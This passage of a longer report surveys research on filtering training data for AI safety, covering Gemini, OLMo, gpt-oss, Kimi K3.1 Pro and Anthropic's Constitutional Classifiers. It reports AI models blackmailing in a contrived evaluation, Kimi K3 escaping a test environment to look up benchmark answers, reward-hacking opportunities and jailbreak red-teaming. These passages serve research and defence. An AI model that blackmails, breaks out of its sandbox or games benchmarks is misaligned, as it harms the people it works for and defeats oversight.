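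In 2026, two teams tried finding the examples responsible, deleting them and training again, but this mostly failed. One team filtered answers from Gemini, Google's main family of models, and the other filtered the fine-tuning data of OLMo, whose training data is public. Both teams published their results as informal research updates on a forum, not as peer-reviewed papers. The two studies are also not fully independent, because Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team behind the Gemini work, helped supervise the OLMo study.

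### Which training stage shapes Gemini's behaviour

In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reported an attempt to find out which stage of training matters most for safety. The team took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had gone through pretraining only, and fine-tuned them on Gemini's own SFT mixture. They then compared these models with the production versions, which had also gone through reinforcement learning, on several kinds of test:

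- ethical dilemmas, scored for misaligned choices and for signs that the model knew it was in a test
- harmful requests, and harmless requests that look harmful
- a programming task in which the model could cheat on the timing of its code
- ODCV, an existing benchmark
- 50,000 anonymised prompts from users of AI Studio, Google's site for trying out its models

The SFT-only models scored much like the production models throughout. The team concluded that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties come from pretraining and SFT together. The result surprised them, and they warn against assuming it holds for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

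If the finding is right, it is a good reason to work on data, because a developer can edit an SFT dataset much more easily than the text a model generates during reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning had produced most of Gemini's behaviour, that later training might have overridden any improvement to the SFT data. Google DeepMind therefore calls SFT "a high leverage place to intervene".

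The comparison measures only what the later stages add, so it cannot separate the effect of SFT from that of pretraining. Readers of the post raised other doubts. One suggested that Google's reinforcement learning for safety might be weak, in which case another developer could get a very different result. The tests might also miss what reinforcement learning changes. For example, each dilemma was a single prompt, and a model could behave differently over a long task.

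In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) describe this research as part of an effort to get alignment methods into production Gemini models. To do this, Google needs to know how to change the SFT data. The team's next update showed that deleting bad examples is often a poor way to change it.

### Seven explanations for a failed filter

In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Google DeepMind studied three traits that Gemini had after SFT and some other models lacked. The first was negative emotion, which the researchers provoked by repeatedly telling Gemini it was wrong. Another model rated the intensity of the emotion from 0 to 10. The second was date confusion, in which Gemini's responses express doubt that the year is 2026. The researchers used 800 prompts to measure how often this happened when Gemini summarised documents from that year. The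 third was blackmail in a modified version of a well-known test, which the team calls highly contrived.

They considered seven reasons why such a trait might survive filtering:

| Hypothesis | Why the trait would survive |
|---|---|
| Mild examples | Some answers show the trait too faintly for the filter to notice, and the model generalises from them to stronger forms. |
| Subliminal learning | Answers with no visible sign of the trait pass it on from a model with the same starting weights. |
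| Persona from pretraining | The model learned in pretraining what Gemini is like, and fine-tuning teaches it that it is Gemini. |
| Persona from fine-tuning | The remaining answers still suggest the kind of assistant that would have the trait. |
| Gaps in the prompts | The fine-tuning prompts do not settle how to behave in the test, so the model falls back on pretraining. |
| Misleading prompts | The choice of prompts makes the model generalise oddly, even if every answer is perfect. |
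| Fixed in pretraining | Any fine-tuning data would produce an assistant with the trait. |

A persona from pretraining is at least plausible, given that Tice and colleagues found effects of pretraining text about AI that persisted through post-training.

To narrow down the possible causes, the researchers kept the prompts the same and changed which model wrote the answers. If the answers cause the trait, it should depend on which model wrote them, whereas a trait fixed by pretraining should appear regardless.

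### Changing the model that wrote the answers

The team took 10,000 random prompts from OLMo 3's SFT data, paired them with four different sets of answers, and fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on each version. One set was OLMo's original answers, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote one of the other three.

Date confusion and blackmail persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers in the fine-tuning data, but not when the answers were OLMo's original ones. The results with Kimi and GLM were similar, and the trained model tended to score higher when the model that wrote its data also scored higher. Since the prompts were identical, the answers must account for most of the difference.

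The researchers count this as evidence against subliminal learning, because Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro started from different weights. Different starting weights do not rule out the kind of hidden transfer between unrelated models that Draganov and colleagues found. The new model also differed from its teacher, showing less date confusion and more blackmail than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Negative emotion was an exception. It fell when the researchers replaced Gemini's prompts with OLMo's, but changing which model wrote the answers had little effect. They suspect the cause is something specific to Gemini's prompts, such as training on answers to frustrating requests that OLMo's data does not include. Because the three traits behaved differently, a single "Gemini" persona is also unlikely to explain them all.

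The team then looked for smaller groups of prompts that might be responsible. For date confusion, they selected the 734 prompts for which either Gemini's or OLMo's answer mentioned a date. For blackmail, they chose the 540 prompts for which either answer involved role-play. Both groups gave the same pattern:

| Answers to the selected prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Did the trait appear? |
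|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini | Yes |
| OLMo | Gemini | No |
| Gemini | OLMo | Yes |
| None, prompts dropped | Gemini | Yes, almost as before |

A developer would therefore barely reduce the trait by deleting every prompt in the selected group, but would remove it by keeping those prompts and replacing the answers with another model's.

A rough calculation shows how much it mattered which answers the researchers replaced. When they mixed the two sets of answers at random, date confusion rose smoothly with the share $g$ of answers that came from Gemini. If the relation were exactly linear, the rate would be

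$$d(g) = d_0 + g\,(d_1 - d_0)$$

where $d_0$ is the rate with only OLMo's answers and $d_1$ the rate with only Gemini's. Replacing 734 random answers would lower $g$ from 1 to about 0.93 and leave 93% of the difference in place. Replacing the 734 that involved dates removed the trait. Dropping those prompts leaves $g$ at 1, because Gemini wrote everything that remains.

The researchers think that when a developer deletes examples of a behaviour, the model falls back on related behaviour from its remaining training data. A model with no training examples about dates still has to respond when someone shows it a document from 2026, and its other training data leads it towards responding as Gemini would. Replacing the original answers with another model's gives it a different response to learn. The researchers are unsure whether the related behaviour comes from a persona or from ordinary generalisation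 of milder examples.

Blackmail also spread more easily than date confusion. Nearly every group of Gemini answers that the researchers added to OLMo's data increased blackmail, including a group of only 89 answers, less than 1% of the mixture. Those answers came from a safety dataset, WildGuardMix, and were responses to prompts that Gemini or OLMo had refused. An example can therefore look harmless, or even useful for safety, and still contribute to bad behaviour in an unrelated test.

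This is good evidence that deletion and replacement can have very different effects, but it comes from OLMo's prompts rather than the mixture Google uses for Gemini. The team did not try replacing answers to Gemini's own prompts. They also chose the groups by guesswork, so they have not identified which properties of the answers matter.

The blackmail result needs extra caution because a weaker model may fail to blackmail only because it misses the opportunity. The finished OLMo model almost never noticed the opportunity. Gemini trained on OLMo's answers noticed it fairly often, only slightly less than the other versions. When it noticed, it blackmailed less often than they did, so lost ability does not explain the whole reduction.

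### Seven behaviours in OLMo

Rosser and Lee (2026) tested deletion more widely, during a short research project at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. They wanted to know whether one could trace a behaviour back to particular fine-tuning examples and remove it by deleting them. They chose seven behaviours that seemed stronger after SFT:

- using bold type and other heavy formatting
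- presenting both sides of a question
- referring to ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning towards politically liberal answers
- leaning towards the positions of the Chinese Communist Party
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

Repeating OLMo's full SFT for every test would have been too expensive, so the researchers instead trained a LoRA adapter on the midtrained OLMo 3 7B. They used about 25,000 documents, a 1% sample of the SFT data that kept the original proportion of each category.

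The researchers tried four ways to find the documents behind each behaviour. In the first, a language model read every document and scored how much it might encourage the behaviour. The second used a probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise the behaviour in OLMo's internal activity. The third compared the shift that fine-tuning caused in that activity on each document with the shift on questions that bring out the behaviour. The fourth, EK-FAC, estimates each example's influence on chosen answers using gradients, which describe how the example changes the model's parameters.

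For every method and behaviour, they deleted the 10% of documents with the highest scores, retrained the model and asked it 100 test questions. For comparison, they also deleted the same number of documents at random. Apart from one misleading result, targeted deletion at 10% did better than random deletion only for refusal. Deleting 25% gave little improvement.

The misleading result came from using the probe to filter out references to ethical frameworks. The filtering seemed to work, but the model also scored like the midtrained one on every other behaviour. The fine-tuning had apparently gone badly, so the model rarely showed any typical assistant behaviour.

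The number of obvious examples may matter little, as with the phrase "your feelings are valid". Only about 0.2% of the documents (50 out of 25,000) combined "valid" with words such as "feelings" or "concern". Deleting 2,500 documents that the methods had linked to the behaviour did not make the model use the phrase less often.

Editing the data also failed in one test. Rosser and Lee removed the bold markers from the training documents, but the resulting model used bold in as many of its answers as before. A reader who tried a quick replication with Claude reported that removing bold from the right documents did help, but warned that the replication might contain mistakes. The reader also got a starting rate of 69% for the untuned model, compared with Rosser and Lee's 29%. The result on bold type is therefore less certain than the others.

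### Behaviour that was there before fine-tuning

Rosser and Lee favour the explanation that the midtrained model already had most of these behaviours. OLMo's 100 billion tokens of midtraining data include worked reasoning and instructions, some from the collection that its developers later adapted for SFT. Fine-tuning would then mainly teach the model to act consistently as an assistant, and the model would show the other behaviours as part of that role.

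Results from training on only part of the SFT data support this. When the researchers used only coding problems, or only reasoning and science problems, the model still became more inclined to present both sides and to lean liberal. Coding problems can hardly have taught either tendency directly. Formatting and validation of feelings appeared more weakly, and refusal did not increase.

They found further support by having the midtrained and fine-tuned models finish answers that were cut off just before the fine-tuned model had shown the behaviour. For most behaviours, the midtrained model continued in much the same way as the fine-tuned one. Refusal and validation of feelings were the exceptions, which suggests that SFT had taught those two.

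The researchers also tried starting from an OLMo model that had not gone through midtraining. Deletion worked somewhat better with this model, especially for validation of feelings, but they still considered the effect small. Midtraining therefore probably explains only part of the failure.

The substitute for full SFT was rather weak. Only 49% of its answers were usable as those of an assistant, compared with 98% for the published OLMo model and 14.5% for the midtrained one. The number of test questions was small too. If a model shows a behaviour in half of its answers, a test of 100 questions has a standard error of

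$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = 0.05$$

or five percentage points, so the study could have missed a modest benefit from filtering. It also leaves open whether full fine-tuning on all the data would make behaviours easier to trace to particular examples.

A commenter objected that the post's title overstated the result. One of the researchers replied that they associated data filtering with post-training and agreed that the work is not relevant to pretraining. The study is therefore not evidence against filtering dangerous knowledge out of pretraining data.

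### When deletion does work

The same methods worked much better on a problem that Rosser and Lee had created themselves. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Fine-tuning on the mixture produced emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations too. They then deleted half of the data in several ways:

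| Method for choosing what to delete | Share of bad advice deleted | Misaligned answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Internal activity | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 97.3% | 0% |
| Known source of each example | 100% | 0% |

The judge's success shows that the methods can work, but the test was easy because half the data was bad, all of it concerned finance, and the researchers knew in advance how much to delete. Finding a few dozen documents that encourage an ordinary habit is much harder.

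The table also suggests that some bad examples do more harm than others. Filtering with EK-FAC removed slightly more of the bad advice than filtering with the method based on internal activity, but left twice as many misaligned answers. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) studied such differences directly in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* and found that deleting examples according to their estimated influence could substantially weaken or strengthen emergent misalignment. A simple score for how harmful each example looked could also identify the important examples. The influence scores worked best on the model that had produced them, so a developer may have to recalculate them for each new model.

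Results from narrow datasets may not carry over to broad ones. *Narrow finetuning is different*, a forum post on such experiments, points out that training on one kind of data leaves most of a model's other behaviour unspecified. If a model behaves badly only because of 6,000 examples of bad advice, deleting them removes the cause. When a model is trained on a normal SFT mixture, its behaviour has many overlapping causes, so deleting one set of examples may not change it.

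Refusal was the one behaviour in OLMo's broad mixture that responded to deletion. Rosser and Lee confirmed the connection when they took the documents they had linked to refusal and added them to the coding-only data, and the model began refusing again. Such tests are useful for finding which data supports a safeguard. The result is also a warning, because a filter that removes conversations about harmful requests might remove the examples that teach the model to refuse them.

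Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) reports a more important success, because it concerns a harmful behaviour in a real data mixture. During direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer over another, OLMo 2 7B learned to comply with certain harmful requests that it had refused after SFT. Goodfire used a probe to rank the 378,000 pairs of answers in the DPO data by how closely they matched this change in behaviour.

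Deleting the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, about 8% of the data, reduced the harmful behaviour by 63% without lowering scores on tests of general performance. Many of these pairs seemed to be mislabelled, with a harmful answer marked as better than a refusal. Switching the labels instead reduced the behaviour by 78% but slightly lowered performance in mathematics. Applying the trained probe to the whole dataset cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for a language model.

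The pairs in this dataset directly rewarded the behaviour that the researchers wanted to remove. A filter has much less to detect in an OLMo document that contributes slightly to a liberal lean, or in a Gemini answer that contributes slightly to blackmail. Deletion seems to work best when training has taught something new through identifiable examples, but this isn't a reliable rule. SFT also seems to have taught OLMo to validate feelings, and deletion from the normal mixture did not remove that habit.

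### Deleting examples or replacing their source

Goodfire's researchers also tried removing data based on which model had written it. Leaving out the worst four of the twenty models that contributed to the preference dataset reduced the harmful behaviour by 84%, more than deleting individual pairs or switching their labels did. This may have removed more data than the other methods, so it is not clear that selecting by source is more efficient. The result still suggests that the model behind an answer can be a better guide to what should be removed than the answer's visible content.

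*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, a 2026 study of training data for AI agents, similarly found that models trained on records of another model's work could pick up a disposition of that model even after the harmful actions had been removed from the records. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) reports that a more elaborate way of choosing what to delete, based on estimates of each example's influence, worked inconsistently against subliminal learning.

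Replacement therefore looks more promising than deletion for behaviour that comes from the model that wrote the data. The developer keeps the prompts and has a model without that behaviour write new answers. The DeepMind results suggest that replacing 5% to 7% of the answers may be enough if the developer can find the right ones. If Rosser and Lee's result with bold type holds up, light editing is a poor substitute because it leaves most of the original model's text in place.

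The replacement model may bring other unwanted traits, and if it is less capable, its answers may make the trained model worse at difficult tasks. A developer at the frontier may have no equally capable model that lacks the original trait. Google DeepMind suggests first getting one model to behave well, for example through reinforcement learning, and then using its answers to train later models. This could improve several generations of models, but an unnoticed flaw in the first model could also spread to them.

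Developers can also add data that demonstrates the behaviour they want. In *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, the next update in the DeepMind series, researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on synthetic documents and conversations meant to teach positive traits. The conversations instilled the traits robustly, including in situations unlike the training examples. This fits the earlier evidence from pretraining that adding examples of good behaviour can be more effective than removing bad ones.

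Nobody has yet tried replacing the answers behind the seven OLMo behaviours that Rosser and Lee studied. That experiment would help show whether replacement works generally or mainly for traits peculiar to Gemini. If an assistant presents both sides because nearly every available model does so, having a different model write its training data may make no difference.

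## What developers report about data filtering in released models

Google DeepMind has published a detailed account of filters that failed, but most developers only describe roughly what they removed. To judge how much protection a filter gave, outsiders need a comparison with the same model trained without the filter, and few companies have published one.

### DALL·E 2 and the bias its filter added

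OpenAI made such a comparison in 2022 for DALL·E 2, an image generator. It trained classifiers to recognise sexual and violent pictures and deleted those they flagged from the training data. The company preferred to delete too much rather than too little, reasoning that it is easier to teach a finished model something new than to make it forget something it has learned.

The filtered model produced more pictures of men than the unfiltered one when a prompt did not mention gender. According to OpenAI, the original collection probably showed women in sexualised pictures more often than men, so the filter deleted a larger share of the images of women. The classifiers may also have been biased.

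OpenAI corrected this by changing how much each remaining image counted in training. It trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the filtered or the unfiltered collection. If that classifier sees equal numbers from both, the right weight for an image $x$ is

$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid x)}{P(\text{filtered} \mid x)} = \frac{p_{\text{unfiltered}}(x)}{p_{\text{filtered}}(x)}$$

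If the filter reduced one kind of image from 10% of the collection to 8%, each remaining image of that kind would get a weight of 1.25. The weights largely restored the balance between men and women, but weighting can't bring back a kind of image that the filter removed completely. It presumably also gives extra weight to borderline images that the filter let through, since similar images have become scarcer.

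OpenAI found this bias because it had an unfiltered model to compare with. Tests for explicit content would not have revealed it. The same could happen with text, where a filter for weapons knowledge might also reduce the amount of writing about public health or the history of a particular country.

### gpt-oss and a reused filter

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight language models. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), the company used the CBRN filters it had built for GPT-4o to remove harmful content from the pretraining data, especially hazardous knowledge about biosecurity. It also roughly halved the weight of several biology datasets in the mixture.

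Halving a dataset removes few facts if each fact appears in many documents. If a fact appears in $k$ documents and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, the chance that the fact disappears is $2^{-k}$, or about 3% for five documents. If OpenAI instead kept every document but showed each one to the model less often, no facts disappeared.

OpenAI has not published results for a version of gpt-oss trained without the filter. On WMDP's biology questions, gpt-oss-120b, the larger model, did about as well as Llama 4 Maverick. The filter left no visible gap in the knowledge WMDP tests, though it may have removed material more dangerous than anything WMDP covers.

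The better evidence about the safety of the release comes from OpenAI's own attack on the model. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a simulated adversary with technical skill, a large computing budget and the ability to collect specialised data. For biology, the researchers trained gpt-oss-120b to browse the web and then trained it on material from human experts. An internal advisory group concluded that even this version did not reach "High" capability in biological and chemical risk, the level at which OpenAI's rules call for stronger safeguards. The group reached the same conclusion for cyber risk.

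This test was much more demanding than asking the released model questions, because it covered both retraining and looking things up. It supports OpenAI's claim that publishing the weights was acceptable by OpenAI's own standard, but it provides very little evidence about the filter, because an unfiltered gpt-oss might also have been too weak to reach the threshold. If so, a stronger model with the same filter could still exceed it.

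Stella Biderman, who runs EleutherAI, told Fortune that large developers could easily do experiments like *Deep Ignorance*, and "who knows if they do it". She attributes the secrecy to competition and worries about copyright (Goldman, *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*, 2025). Both are reasons to hide the contents of a corpus, but a company could publish a filter's effect on test scores without revealing much about its sources.

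### Llama and Gemma

Meta chose to do little extra filtering for Llama 2 in 2023, partly because excessive filtering can erase groups of people from the data. OpenAI had found a similar problem with DALL·E 2. Meta also argued that a model trained on the text such filtering would remove needs fewer examples in safety training, which fits the later experiments on toxicity. For Llama 3 in 2024, Meta removed websites likely to contain unsafe material, adult content or a lot of personal information. Filtering by website can remove a pornography site but is unlikely to remove a virology paper on a respected journal's site.

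Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes "considerable safety filtering" of the pretraining data, meant to make the models less likely to produce harmful content. The company's policies cover child sexual abuse material, personal information, hate speech, dangerous instructions, sexually explicit text and medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus. These categories describe what Google does not want Gemma to write, so an outsider can't tell from them whether Google removed any dual-use biology from the training data, or how much text it filtered out. Google also trained the models against the same behaviour with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a low rate of harmful answers from the finished model would not show how much the filter contributed.

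*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* cites Llama 3 and Gemma as evidence that filtering is widespread in production models. That is true of filtering in general, but it does not show that most companies filter out weapons knowledge, or that they do it as aggressively as O'Brien and colleagues did.

### What Evo 2 and ESM3-open left out

Developers of biological models can describe their exclusions much more exactly, because sequence databases record which organism each sequence came from. Evo 2 was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes. The training data for ESM3-open, an open-weight protein model, excluded a large set of viral proteins.

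ESM3-open's developers also measured the effect of the exclusions. The model became substantially worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins but changed little on other proteins. Few other developers of released models have shown that a filter removed an ability and left related ones intact. However, an average over viral proteins can hide large differences between virus families, as AISI later found in its own models.

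Evo 2 has no published unfiltered version, so nobody can measure in the same way how much ability it lost to filtering. Because the excluded sequences are public in both cases, fine-tuning could probably restore most of the missing ability cheaply. The exclusions are good evidence that filtering can be selective, but they do little to justify treating it as the main reason a model is safe to publish.

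### Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without the cuts

In October 2026, Moonshot published a comparison for a much larger model, the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company removed material on cyberattacks before releasing the weights. The model's predecessor, K3, had drawn scrutiny in August after it escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online, as Constantin reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

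According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a commentary on Moonshot AI's announcement, the company removed security-related data from midtraining and from the reinforcement-learning tasks, but kept general coding tasks in both. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of K3 with much more post-training, so it presumably retained whatever K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining. The experiment therefore tested filtering only in the later stages of training, and a more thorough filter applied from the start might do better.

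The test measured whether the model could turn recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, into working exploits. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts at each task. Moonshot compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. The table shows the published scores for both versions and three other models, and its last column is inferred from the percentages.

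| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if there were 21 |
|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1% | 12 |
| K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

All five percentages match a test of 21 tasks to the first decimal place. A test of 42 would also fit, but only if every model solved an even number of tasks. If there were 21 tasks, the headline figure of 9.5 percentage points means that the model solved two fewer tasks after the cuts, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

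Even taken at face value, the cuts removed only a small part of what the model had gained since K3. Without them the score rose by 57.2 points, and the cuts took back 9.5 of these, or

$$\frac{90.5 - 81.0}{90.5 - 33.3} \approx 17\%$$

Maier reports that Moonshot traced the growth in hacking ability to security content in the midtraining data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. If those had been the main causes, removing them should have cut the gain by far more than a sixth. Either the filter missed a lot, or most of the ability came from general improvement at programming. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, favours the second explanation in *Closing in on Mythos 5*. He concludes that filtering slows the growth of cyber ability but does not stop it while general coding ability keeps improving, and he reports that Moonshot's team also credited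 better coding data.

The limit of three attempts also matters, because a real attacker can keep trying. If all tasks were equally hard and each attempt were independent, which is unrealistic, a success rate of 90.5% within three attempts would imply about 54% per attempt, and 81.0% would imply about 43%. The filtered model would then need four or five attempts to match the unfiltered model's three-attempt score.

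Moonshot defends the release by comparing K3.1 Pro with existing models. The Indian Express quotes its aim of not extending the "absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights, and Maier adds that the company ranks K3.1 Pro behind proprietary models that have been public for at least three months. Other test results support this. In a table in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, published by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, K3.1 Pro scored 74.7 on one exploit benchmark and 20.7 on another. Three leading closed models scored between 83 and 100 on the first and between 30.4 and 42.4 on the second. The table has no results on these tests for the unfiltered version, so it can't be used to measure the filter's effect.

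The comparison with closed models also leaves out the safeguards that only a hosted model can have. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 5 November. Colville reports that Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, found it the strongest open-weight model on its cyber benchmarks, and that the model refused none of the questions on safety grounds. By that measure, the release extended what freely available models can do, even after filtering. The model's size hinders misuse somewhat, since the full weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, too much for an ordinary computer. But someone with enough hardware has little need to restore the missing knowledge, because the released model already solves four fifths of the tasks.

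Moonshot still deserves credit for publishing the comparison. Without it, outsiders would know only that the company had removed hacking data, and many would assume the removal had a much larger effect than it did.

O'Brien warned that same autumn that companies treat filtering as a robust safeguard for open weights. He thinks open-weight developers are only now starting to invest in the simplest available measure, and that they have neglected research into models that resist being taught the missing knowledge. One reader, who had seen few open-weight developers discuss filtering at all, asked which companies he meant. The question is fair, because the public record contains more vague statements than bold claims. Moonshot's release is the clearest case for O'Brien's concern, because the news coverage led with the cuts and the model remained very good at hacking.

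### Why Anthropic prefers classifiers

Jerry Wei reports that Anthropic decided not to rely on data filtering to guard against chemical and biological weapons, though he grants that the idea is attractive in principle. The company found that removing only text directly about such weapons had a relatively small effect on what its models could do in these areas. Broader filters gave mixed results. Wei accepts that more research could have improved them, but he thinks success would probably have required removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry. That would have made the models much less useful to scientists, and Anthropic was not sure the reduction in risk was worth it.

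Wei also expects filtering to become less effective as models do more of their own research with tools instead of relying on what they remember. He says Anthropic also tried filtering data of this kind and did not get enough assurance against misuse, but he does not explain what the data was or how the company tested the result.

Anthropic instead uses what it calls Constitutional Classifiers. Wei argues for them on the grounds that they are strong and that the company can easily update them.

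Wei limits his conclusion to chemical and biological weapons. He does not rule out filtering for other kinds of misuse or for misaligned models, especially in areas with little or no dual use. His example is papers on AI control, the study of how to keep a model from causing harm even if it is trying to. Most users would lose nothing if a model had never read about the monitoring its developer uses. This exception is consistent with his main objection to filtering, which is that it hinders legitimate science. Anthropic has published no test of whether such a filter would work.

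Wei's account may be consistent with Anthropic's experiment of August 2025, although some readers saw a contradiction because the experiment sounded much more positive. In that experiment, Chen and colleagues cut the above-chance score by a third, which was a fall of 2.9 points on WMDP and could reasonably be described as "relatively small".

A participant in the forum debate about Wei's post made a stronger claim. They said that Anthropic had filtered some CBRN material from Claude Opus 4's training data to keep the model below a threshold in the company's safety policy, but that the model had not ended up conclusively below it. The threshold concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make CBRN weapons. A model that crosses it needs the protections Anthropic calls ASL-3.

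Anthropic's announcement supports the part about the outcome. When the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied ASL-3 protections as a precaution. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. The part about the filter and its purpose is one person's account and should count as unconfirmed. If it is correct, Opus 4 is the most relevant case, because a developer tried to base a safety claim about a frontier model on filtering and could not. Even then, the result would not show that the filter was useless, because nobody outside the company knows how an unfiltered Opus 4 would have scored.

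The same participant pointed out that Anthropic's standard was demanding, because a filter had to keep a model below the threshold even when the model could use tools. A filter that fails that test can still stop some people from getting help, or delay them.

O'Brien was glad that Wei had shared the company's experience, but thought others should want more evidence before changing their minds in either direction. Besides raising questions about method, he asked how much dangerous ability each filter had removed compared with knowledge of neighbouring science, and whether Anthropic had tried to repair the damage by training on additional safe material. Without those figures, the "small effects" could be due either to a subject that can't be separated from ordinary science or to a filter that nobody had worked on for long. Another participant noted that several of Wei's key sentences are predictions.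 For example, Wei writes that filtering would "likely" have required very broad cuts, which suggests that Anthropic did not try them all.

O'Brien partly agreed with Wei, since he also expects simple filters to have trouble removing data precisely. He also observed that a developer can weigh the scientific downsides of filtering as Wei does only if it has other safeguards. Anthropic has them because it hosts its models, but Wei's reasons for preferring classifiers do not apply to open-weight models.

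Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been more hopeful about related methods for open-weight models. In a July post quoted in a press release from AE Studio (2026), he mentioned the two organisations' work on modular training, which produced GRAM, as a possibly promising way to make open models safer. AE Studio's chief executive went further, saying that "the released model" behaved as if it had never learned the information. The models were small experimental ones, not products.

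Each of these companies speaks well of the safeguard that suits its business. Classifiers work on the hosted models that Anthropic sells access to, but not on the weights that Moonshot publishes. These business interests don't make either company wrong, but they are a reason to want the underlying numbers.

### What official texts ask for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, lists filtering and cleaning training data as an example of a safety measure, along with monitoring inputs and outputs, training models to refuse, and releasing them in stages. A developer that signs the code can choose among these measures, but the measures it uses must be appropriate to the risk and hold up under adversarial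 pressure, including fine-tuning attacks, given how it plans to release the model.

Under that requirement, a filter would be a weak main safeguard for an open-weight model wherever data to restore the missing knowledge is easy to find. The code's example of what to filter is data that might give a model undesirable tendencies, such as reasoning that does not reflect how the model reached its answer. This choice is surprising because experiments on removing knowledge have had much more encouraging results than experiments on removing tendencies.

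The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they curated their training data, including cleaning and filtering, and to give regulators this documentation on request. They must also publish a summary of the training content. Neither rule requires them to measure a filter's effect, so a company could describe its filter in full without knowing whether it made the model less dangerous.

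British guidance from 2023, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, recommended that developers check their training data for material likely to increase dangerous capabilities and consider removing it. Draft Chinese export controls reported by The Indian Express would ban exports of AI that generates malware and restrict tools that help find software vulnerabilities, whatever data they were trained on. Colville mentions a September 2026 report by the Chinese developer Z.ai and Concordia AI that raised filtering as a possible answer to the misuse of open models for hacking, but the proposal had no legal force.

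Regulators could get better evidence by asking for the comparison that most developers leave out. Moonshot could make one at full size because it had changed only the later stages of training. For a pretraining filter, a second frontier model would cost far too much, but a pair of smaller models would not. One participant in the debate about Wei's post estimated that training a 6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens costs about $20,000. That run takes

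$$6ND = 6 \times (6 \times 10^9) \times (5 \times 10^{11}) = 1.8 \times 10^{22}$$

operations, which at the price and efficiency in AISI's protein study would cost about $60,000. Even at the higher figure, a large developer could train filtered and unfiltered models at several sizes, publish both sets of scores, and show whether the gap was growing or shrinking as the models approached the size of the one it meant to release.

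## How safeguards at inference time and in evaluation have performed

Anthropic chose classifiers over data filtering to guard against chemical and biological weapons, and it has published detailed tests of its classifiers. Classifiers protect only hosted models. Auditors can examine any model, but their results are becoming harder to trust.

### How Constitutional Classifiers work

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the first version of the classifiers. It starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the list permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids help with buying or purifying restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training writes questions and answers for each category. The researchers then vary these through translation and paraphrase, add simulated jailbreaks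 and harmless text, and fine-tune language models on the result to act as classifiers. When a new threat appears, the company can edit the list and retrain the classifiers without changing the model they protect.

One classifier reads the user's prompt. The other reads the answer as the model writes it, and estimates after every token whether the complete answer will be harmful. Its training minimises

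$$\sum_{k=1}^{T} \ell\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_{1:k})\big)$$

plus a term for ordinary text prediction. Here $y$ is 1 if the full answer of $T$ tokens is harmful, $p$ is the classifier's estimate from the first $k$ tokens, and $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong estimate. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

### The 2025 tests

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version of its safeguards and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on the vast majority of questions in a subject. A universal jailbreak is a sensible target because a non-expert making a weapon would need reliable answers to many questions. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody got answers to all ten test questions that were even half as detailed as an unprotected model's, and nobody got more than six answers that were fully as detailed.

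That early version also refused far too many harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained a more practical version and ran automated tests on jailbreaks that were not in its training data. The model refused over 95% of them with the classifiers, compared with 14% without them. Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more compute.

These impressive results come from two different systems. People spent thousands of hours attacking the strict classifiers, while the figures for overhead and refusals come from the practical ones.

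### The 2026 successor

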